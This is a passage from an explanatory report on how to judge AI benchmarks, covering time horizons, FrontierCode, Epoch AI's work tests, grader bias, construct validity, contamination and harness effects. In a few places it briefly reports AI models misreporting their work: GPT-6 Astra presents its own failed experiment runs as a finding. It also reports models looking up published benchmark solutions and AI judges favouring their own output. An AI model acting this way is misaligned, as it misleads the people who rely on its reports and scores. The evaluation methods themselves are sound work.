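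The main difficulty is now a lack of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. METR added more tasks for the current version, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even this version has relatively few that the newest models can't do. A horizon longer than the longest tasks is mostly an extrapolation. With the β from the example, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 58% of eight-hour tasks and one with a 16-hour horizon would complete 63%, a difference of one success in 20 tasks.

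Time horizons suit forecasters because the scale is in hours and has no upper limit in principle. They are less useful to a buyer because tasks that take the same time can be very different. Writing a program and calming down an angry client might each take a person eight hours, but METR's figures are about work like programming.

### FrontierCode

Software is the easiest kind of work to grade automatically, because a program can run the code and check what it does. SWE-bench, for years the standard test, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on the solution. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, is no longer useful. Passing such tests shows only that the code works. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes they reviewed that had passed, either for poor quality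 or for breaking the project's conventions. For example, a model might fix an error in how a program handles dates by copying 200 lines and altering one of them. The tests would pass, but anyone who later changed one copy would have to remember the other.

Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, built FrontierCode to measure what those tests miss. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, ask whether the maintainer would merge the model's change into the project. The model gets a copy of a real project and a description of one problem, and works alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version graded solutions using tests the model can't see and a list of criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover whether the change breaks anything else, is cleanly written and follows the project's conventions.

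Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026, and Artificial Analysis already lists version 1.1 among its legacy tests. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the new version, 49.1%. The best model therefore misses the maintainers' standard about half the time. A company can still get a lot of use out of such a model if programmers review every change, but it can't yet rely on the model without that review, at least for problems as hard as these.

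### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Even realistic public tests may not resemble a particular organisation's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* calls it "fundamentally flawed" to predict job automation from complex benchmarks, and gives the example of GDPval, on which AI models overtook people soon after its release. Epoch AI has since built a test from its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects.

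Results for the latest models came out on 17 November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong graded six models by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so someone choosing between them by the index would have missed the 17-point difference.

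These percentages are the share of points a model earned on a checklist. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round of the test, explains that 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over, and that 65% is still a failed task. A model may get its points from the easier criteria. For example, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A checklist could give it credit for running the experiment and writing it up, even though the main conclusion was wrong.

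A model can also have a high average score but finish very few tasks. If a task has 20 criteria and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all 20 only 2% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, which raises that figure somewhat, but a manager should ask for the number of acceptable products as well as the average.

When models failed at research tasks in November, they commonly reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Short questions with one right answer hardly test for these weaknesses. Models did better on well-defined work, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did.

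Claude Fable 5.2 does not lead every test of real work. In the same month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The gap is about six tasks and could easily be chance, but it gives no support to Epoch AI's ranking. Both scores are also lower than they might be because the models' safety filters block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those fields. A biotechnology firm should use the ranking that includes them, since a refusal is no help to it, and someone studying what the models are capable of should use the one that leaves them out.

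The previous pair of models had not shown such a gap. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and 164 on the index. Both got 65% on Epoch AI's tasks in October. So a general index may predict performance at a particular job quite well for one pair of models and badly for the next. Epoch AI's result is strong evidence only about work similar to Epoch AI's.

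Tests of this kind also change as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a task that involved making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The average therefore reflects the tasks that are still hard for AI and understates how much of the whole job AI can do.

### Choosing a grader

Experts are the natural judges of professional work, but they often disagree. On GDPval, two experts who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. If there are no ties, two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

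Using several experts helps if they make mistakes independently. Suppose they do, and that one product in each pair really is better. For two experts to agree 71% of the time, each must pick the better product about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71). The majority of three experts would then be right about 92% of the time. But if all three like the same attractive layout and overlook the same wrong figure, asking more experts won't help.

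Graders may be swayed by how polished a document looks. The GDPval experts praised Claude Opus 4.1 particularly for its formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for its accuracy. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what OpenAI did to make graders judge the work as a paying customer would, rather than by its appearance. The Remote Labor Index tells its graders to take the view of a reasonable client. It is also hard to hide who made each product. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

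Automatic checks cost little to run and give the same result every time, so they are the best choice for anything a program can verify, such as whether the columns of a budget add up. They are inadequate when they check only part of what makes the work good. For example, the maintainers rejected half of the code that passed the tests because it was not good enough to use.

AI judges lie somewhere in between. They can read and assess a report in seconds. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. Under the same assumptions as before, it would pick the better product about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for a single expert. But OpenAI doesn't regard it as a full substitute for experts, and doesn't offer automated grades for all the public tasks.

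The bigger problem is that an AI judge's mistakes tend to go in one direction. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google guidance warning that such judges may favour longer answers, change their verdict when the options are reordered, and score related models more highly. They can also miss answers that are wrong or unsafe. In Epoch AI's November study, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a judge that favours long answers will rank the wordiest model too high however many comparisons it makes.

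An AI judge is safest when grading requires little judgment. In APEX-Agents, the judge checks separate facts, such as whether a report states the correct value for a company, and Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable. It is much riskier to ask a judge which of two marketing plans is better.

A tester who can't afford to have experts grade everything can use them to check the AI judge. Two experts and the judge could all grade the same 100 pairs of products, with the judge grading each pair twice, in opposite orders. If its verdict often changes with the order, it is too unreliable to use. Even if it agrees with each expert about as often as the experts agree with each other, the tester should look at the disagreements. Suppose the judge preferred the longer product in 26 of 30 disagreements. It is partly measuring length, and the tester should rewrite the judge's instructions and try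 again on new pairs.

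## Checking what a candidate test measures

If an AI judge rewards long answers, a test of report writing becomes a test of length. Published tests can have similar hidden faults, which a tester can look for before relying on a score. The checks range from an hour's reading to an experiment with dozens of models, so it makes sense to start with the easiest.

### Reading the documentation

The paper that introduces a test should say what the test measures and justify that claim. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how many papers do this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, for those about language model benchmarks. After an AI model screened the results, 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each.

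| What the paper contains | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first two figures make the field look better than it is. The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, such as those of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most experts would accept. Weak evidence could also count, such as an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

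The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without going through a conference, so it gives little evidence about tests like GDPval or FrontierCode.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations. These are meant for designers, but a tester can use them as a list of questions to ask about any candidate test. They try them out on GSM8K, a well-known set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems from 2021:

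| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Names informal reasoning through school arithmetic, but does not separate reading from logic |
| Measure only that | Slips in arithmetic can cost marks, so the test should come with a calculator |
| Choose representative items | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Admit the limits of reused material | All the problems are new |
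| Prepare for contamination | No secret problems in reserve, and models do worse on new ones of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Repeated runs, with the spread of the results |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the test's validity | Explains how it improves on older sets, but not how school problems relate to reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that readers should be more careful when someone cites it as a test of logical reasoning.

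Some of these faults are hard to spot without thinking about where the items came from. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's success on it does not show that the model can handle awkward numbers. Format requirements can also distort scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a fixed structure, such as a particular computer-readable layout, and a model that gets the chemistry right may still lose marks for a missing bracket. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately or letting the model try again.

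Reading a few dozen items, together with the instructions and the official answers, takes little more time than reading the paper. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* gives an example from bAbI, a set of simple questions about stories. The researchers told models to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions could not answer these correctly, and 47 models got none of the 52 right.

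### Rating what each item demands

16,000 items are too many for anyone to read closely, so ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in 2026, has an AI model rate them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, describes how the method works.

They first wrote 18 rubrics, which are instructions for rating how much an item demands of something. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and mostly come from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list of 14. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover what makes an item harder without requiring more ability: atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared before, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need. Each rubric describes demand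 levels from 0 to 5, with three example items per level, and level 5 includes everything harder. A separate number records how hard it is to guess the answer.

A false-belief question about someone whose marble was moved while they were out might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A page of ten easy sums that must all be right has a higher volume than a single sum, but it doesn't demand a higher level of quantitative reasoning.

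Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. For each benchmark they then drew a demand histogram, which counts the items at each level of each scale. An invented logic test with 100 items might look like this:

| Demand level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Specialist knowledge | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

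This test has two faults. Nearly all its items require the same amount of reasoning, so it can't distinguish a very good reasoner from a fairly good one. The amount of knowledge they require varies a lot, so the models' scores will depend largely on what they know. Zhou and colleagues found both faults in real benchmarks. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

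The next step is to measure a model's ability on each scale. The tester takes the items whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other, works out the model's success rate at each level of demand and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model released in 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science, based on 3,785 items.

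A model's average score changes with the mix of items, but its ability score hardly does. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 items right. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, so its ability score would still be 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, because item difficulty comes from the ratings rather than from the results of a group of test takers, as it does in item response theory.

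Finally, Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether a model would get a particular item right. They trained a separate prediction program for each of 15 models and measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The programs averaged 0.84 on new items from tasks in their training data, 0.81 on tasks left out of that data and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of it.

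A rival method, which trained a language model to make predictions from the text of the questions, also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Training took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds for the programs that used the ratings.

These results are good evidence that the ratings capture something real about what makes items hard for a model. The program is less impressive as an everyday tool, because most users care about unfamiliar material, and its score of 0.75 there means it still ranks one pair in four the wrong way round. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That number seems to be GPT-4o's 0.88 on familiar tasks, which was among the best results and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

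### Why one model can reason and not reason

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues apply the ratings to an old argument about whether language models can reason. Some researchers have cited high scores on reasoning tests as proof that they can, and others have cited low scores as proof that they can't. The scores of one small DeepSeek model from 2025 could support either side. It got nearly everything right on GSM8K, but scored 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of Olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the harder half.

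The three tests make very different demands. GSM8K is at the low end of the reasoning scales. The easier Olympiad problems are mostly around level 3, and the harder ones mostly at level 4. Suppose the model's chance of success follows a simple curve, with its ability at 3.2:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2.5\,(3.2 - \text{demand}))}$$

At level 2 the exponent is −2.5 × 1.2 = −3, and the chance is 95%. At level 3 it is 62%, and at level 4 it is 12%. This curve is only an illustration, with numbers picked to match the scores, and the Olympiad problems also require more knowledge. But it shows why the useful question is how much reasoning a model can manage, since the same ability can produce a score above 90% on one test and below 15% on another.

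A test's difficulty can also have little to do with reasoning. GPQA contains multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are difficult to answer even with a search engine. Most of this difficulty comes from the specialist knowledge they require, although AI companies often cite GPQA as evidence of reasoning. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, requires more knowledge than the rest but, if anything, slightly less reasoning.

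Length can have the same effect. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper, tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Models did well with a few discs but failed with many, which the paper took as a sign that they do not really reason. Zhou and colleagues found that adding discs mainly increases the number of moves. Ten discs require at least 1,023 moves. A player who gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³), even though every move follows the same simple rule.

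### How far to trust an AI's ratings

All of this depends on ratings by GPT-4o, which was also one of the 15 models under test. To check these ratings, five people rated samples of the items and then agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The five people's agreement with one another before they conferred was about the same (0.83). They gave 900 ratings, about one for every 320 of GPT-4o's.

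The choice of AI rater matters only a little. When Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, predictions were almost as accurate on familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks (0.84, 0.81 and 0.74). With a much smaller Llama model, they were somewhat less accurate (0.80, 0.76 and 0.71). Shuffling the answer options of 200 questions hardly changed GPT-4o's ratings. The items it rated differently from people were also almost unrelated to the items it got wrong, so it does not seem to have rated questions as hard just because it couldn't answer them.

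GPT-4o made some mistakes in its ratings. One question asked what results from fertilisation. People rated it 0 for knowledge of applied science, presumably because it is basic biology, but GPT-4o rated it 4. Anyone who has an AI rate a new test should therefore check a sample of the ratings by hand, particularly on the scales that matter for the decision.

The items are also now too easy, which is a more serious limit. Even in 2025 the best models often succeeded at level 5. For a model that gets most level 5 items right, the 50% point lies beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues found it by assuming that success falls to zero by level 20, so an ability estimate well above 5 depends partly on that assumption. Current models are far stronger, and a tester would need many items at levels 6 and 7 to measure them. The histograms remain useful because they describe the tests rather than the models.

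### A worked example with four tests

Ratings show what a test appears to demand. To find out what its scores depend on, the tester has to give it to many models along with other tests and see which scores rise and fall together. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several constructs by each of several methods. Suppose a tester has a new multiple-choice reading test and gives 50 models four tests: reading and logic, each in a multiple-choice and a written version. Here are two possible sets of correlations, both invented:

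| Pair of tests | What they share | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (choice) and reading (written) | Construct | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Logic (choice) and logic (written) | Construct | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Reading (choice) and logic (choice) | Format | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Reading (written) and logic (written) | Format | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Reading (choice) and logic (written) | Neither | 0.35 | 0.45 |
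| Reading (written) and logic (choice) | Neither | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In outcome 1, the two reading tests agree closely although their formats differ, which is convergent evidence. The new test agrees much less with either logic test, which is discriminant evidence. In outcome 2, models' results on the new test predict their results on the multiple-choice logic test better than they predict their results on the written reading test. The new test may be measuring skill at multiple choice, so the tester should look for a different test.

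Small differences between correlations in such a table could easily be due to chance. With 50 models, a correlation of 0.50 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.68. Unreliability also lowers correlations. If the two reading tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, their expected correlation is at most √(0.6 × 0.7), about 0.65, even if they measure exactly the same thing. Before rejecting a test for poor agreement, the tester should check whether longer versions agree better.

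### The study of 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) applied this reasoning to existing benchmarks. The researchers grouped 56 of them by what they are supposed to measure. Seventeen test capability (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation) and 39 test safety. The researchers gave 53 models up to 1,000 items from each benchmark and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped four benchmarks because the leading models' scores were too close together, and four others, including bAbI, because the answer format distorted the ranking.

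Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with one another. The researchers also hid a fifth of the answers to individual items and predicted them from the rest, assuming either one ability behind a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Assuming separate abilities improved the predictions even less for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. Someone who adds a reasoning benchmark to a knowledge benchmark may therefore learn very little from it.

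The set-up may have contributed to this. On multiple-choice questions, the models could write only five tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough to give a letter but not to write out any reasoning. This limit may make reasoning tests look more like knowledge tests than they do in normal use.

Safety tests showed the opposite pattern, as tests with the same label often gave conflicting results. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a word like "bias" covers many different things. Refusal and over-refusal tests did relate to each other as designers intended. Refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests.

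As in outcome 2, format mattered a great deal. The researchers estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each raised the correlation between pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Format had about twice the effect of concept (0.275 compared with 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests with an AI judge and all others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

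BBQ is the clearest case of a misleading name, and it is often the only test of bias that companies report when they release a model. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (margin of error 0.07 to 0.23).

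### Looking inside a benchmark

A single benchmark can also contain items that measure different things. *BenchMIRT*, published in the same month by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looks for such items with an extension of item response theory. The extension allows for several abilities instead of the usual one, and estimates how well each question distinguishes strong models from weak ones on each ability.

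Ai2 analyzed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. The method found two main dimensions that matched the reasoning and safety labels, although it did not have those labels. The researchers repeated the analysis and found the same two dimensions.

It also found BBQ closer to reasoning than to safety. The two studies used different methods, so their agreement makes it hard to defend BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge about things like biological weapons, was also closer to reasoning, but models that reasoned better got lower scores because the scoring gives credit for not supplying the knowledge. A safety officer would want to know whether a model did well because it refused or because it lacked the knowledge.

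HarmBench tests whether models go along with harmful requests. Its requests to write a phishing email reflected safety much more than its requests for the lyrics of a copyrighted song. A company mainly worried about fraud should score the two groups separately.

The method can find only dimensions that the chosen benchmarks measure, so Ai2's two dimensions may reflect its choice of two kinds of test. Some of the six reasoning benchmarks, such as GPQA, also depend heavily on knowledge, so the dimension Ai2 calls general reasoning may be broader than reasoning.

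### When everything correlates with everything

The main objection to all studies of this kind is that AI models improve at many things together, so almost any two tests will correlate if the sample mixes large, recent models with small, old ones. A high correlation between a reasoning test and a knowledge test may show only that scores on both depend on a model's size or release date. The same objection weakened the case for Krakauer's general factor.

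Statisticians can estimate what the correlation between tests x and y would be among models of equal size, z:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose three tests each have a correlation of 0.90 with model size. Two of them test reading and correlate at 0.90 with each other. The third tests logic and correlates at 0.81 with both. Controlling for size reveals a difference between reading and logic that is hard to see in these high correlations. The correlation between the reading tests falls to (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 0.47, and the correlation between reading and logic falls to (0.81 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or zero.

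*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* acknowledges that it did not make such a correction. The open models in its sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the paper's failure to separate reasoning from knowledge is weaker evidence than it looks. Its findings did hold when the researchers separately analysed 27 models from before October 2024 and 26 later ones. This makes release date a less likely explanation, but it does little to rule out size, because both groups still mixed small and large models.

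*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis from the University of Oxford that came out in February 2026, deals with size directly. It used results from a public leaderboard of open models on a set of varied tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which seemed to be little more than a stand-in for size. A rival method, called observational scaling laws, condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses these, in place of size, to predict its results on other tasks. The main number again turned out to be a stand-in for size, and because the method ignores measurement error, it also fits the noise in the particular benchmarks. The thesis instead treats size as one influence on ability, and ability as something that scores reflect only with some error. In simplified form:

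$$\text{ability} = a + b \log(\text{size}) + u, \qquad \text{score} = \lambda \times \text{ability} + \text{error}$$

Here u is whatever makes a model better or worse than others of its size, and λ is how strongly the test reflects the ability. When the equations included several abilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted the data better, even after accounting for its complexity. It also predicted results on unseen tasks better than observational scaling laws did. However, the approach requires each AI model's size, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models.

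A tester could instead compare only models of similar strength, but their true scores differ little, so reliability drops, as it did for the five leading models in the first section. Correcting for size also lowers reliability. In the example above, the correction leaves only 19% of the variation in each test. If each test has a reliability of 0.90, more than half of that remainder is error, so a tester would need longer tests or many more models.

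ADeLe avoids the problem in another way, by calculating each model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so newer, stronger models cannot change the results for older ones. But items that demand a lot of one ability often demand a lot of another, and separating those abilities requires items that are hard in only one respect, which are scarce in existing benchmarks.

The objection also affects some findings more than others. Shared improvement pushes correlations up, so it can't explain why refusal and over-refusal go in opposite directions. It could explain part of the BBQ result, since reasoning tests may be the best indicators of a model's general strength. But in that case, a company that reports BBQ as a measure of bias would still mostly be reporting how strong its model is.

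### Hardt on rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. In 2012, for instance, a neural network's win on the ImageNet image benchmark set off the deep learning boom.

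Hardt argues that a benchmark's ranking can be trustworthy even when its scores are not. A score of 80% on ImageNet does not mean that a program will recognise 80% of the objects in someone's kitchen. But the ranking of programs held up when researchers rebuilt the benchmark, and a ranking was enough to show which ideas to pursue.

Ranking models by their test scores worked while everyone trained on the same data. Language models learn from different data, and some developers include a lot of material that resembles the tests, so a ranking partly reflects how much each developer prepared for them. In a 2025 study with Guanhua Zhang and Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for nearly all the differences between models.

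If the common factor grows stronger when all models get the same practice, it isn't just a nuisance to remove, and some of what looks like separate abilities may be differences in preparation. That result matters to someone deciding which open model to train further. A law firm that buys a finished product can't retrain the model, so it needs to know how well the product works as delivered. It can use published rankings to draw up a shortlist, but should make the final choice by testing the products on its own documents.

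## Giving the test and comparing the result with people

A law firm that tests AI products on its own documents still has to decide what to tell the model, which tools to allow, how long to let it work and how many documents to include. Each choice can change the result. A tester who uses published items must also first deal with the risk that the official answers are wrong or that the model has seen them.

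### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench, after engineers had tried to filter out faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on it (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*).

One reason was that many of the automatic checks on models' solutions were wrong. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In one, the checks require a function name that the description given to the model never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses any other name. OpenAI considered the 82 problems, which make up 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to solve.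 A perfect programmer who knew only the descriptions might therefore not score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the project. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each could repeat the official solution or exact details of the description for some problems.

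The two faults make each other worse, since a model that has memorized the official solution can pass a check that rejects other correct ones. The last few points on the benchmark may therefore reflect memory more than programming ability. But OpenAI's audit did not measure how many points contamination had added to any model's score.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice, estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. Whenever they rewrote a task's description, an engineer who had seen neither the original description nor the official solution had to solve the task from the new text. They also blocked internet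 access, because some models had looked up the published solutions.

Few testers have 404 hours of engineers' time available. A quicker check is to look for items that weak models get right more often than strong ones. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of the reading benchmark SQuAD in which such items were much more likely to have a wrong official answer.

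### Private, fresh and altered items

The surest protection against contamination is to write new items and keep them private, but this is expensive, and one careless upload can expose them. Recent items, such as programming problems from the past month, are cheaper but lose their value once developers train a model on newer data. A tester can also alter old items by keeping the task and changing the details a model may remember. The difference between the model's scores on the original and altered items then gives some idea of how much familiarity helped.

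Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this with SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code within files, and rewrote the code around each fault so that it looked different but did the same thing. All four models they tested did worse:

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
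| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model took only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, the new names caused most of the drop, and rewording the description caused little or none of it.

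Names also help a programmer who has never seen a project before, so the altered problems may simply be harder. Chen and colleagues give the example of renaming "QuerySet" to "LedgerSuite", which describes the code less clearly. To check, they altered 110 problems created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.3% both before and after the changes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model solved only 19 problems. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as on the old benchmark, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance variation could easily offset a drop that small.

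*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of contamination by deliberately contaminating models. Singh invented 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on a fact that nobody could work out from the task. One copy of a model learned the facts for half the tasks and another copy learned the rest, so Singh could compare a copy that knew the fact with one that didn't on every task. Across two models and two kinds of programming, knowing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The advantage was about the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed their structure.

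A model can therefore keep much of an unfair advantage on altered items, so a small drop in its score doesn't prove that the original score was fair. Singh's figures can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because they depend on how often the models saw the facts and on tasks that nobody could solve without those facts.

Other studies have found similar drops. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), all 14 models tested scored lower on altered versions of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewrote 100 MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly, and six models scored seven points lower on average. Rankings seem to change less than scores, as Hardt argues for models with similar preparation. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found lower scores in 13 of 16 comparisons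 on altered coding problems, but the only models to swap ranks had been 0.2 points apart.

### Prompts, harnesses and budgets

Small changes to a prompt can affect even strong models' scores. *Brittlebench* (2026) made changes such as extra spaces, typing errors and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful of four categories of change lowered accuracy by about 6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9% for GPT-5. Both models are now old, but trying three or four wordings on a small sample takes little time. If the scores differ, the tester should report the range.

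The harness, meaning the instructions, tools and software around the model, can matter far more. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran several models on CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. These are the scores of two models on 39 tasks, with slightly different reasoning settings in some harnesses:

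| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |

In the first two harnesses, the models are one task apart. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 looks about twice as good. One cause is that GPT-5.4 read its answer from a picture of a graph in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in its developer's harness, where it mostly used the numbers the code produced. Reading a graph usually gave the right answer if the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when models did it because they had given up on the code.

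Harness effects aren't always this large. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses each on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Two models' scores varied by less than two points, and the third's by 7.5. The amount of text used could vary more than accuracy, as one model used twice as much per solved task in one harness as in another.

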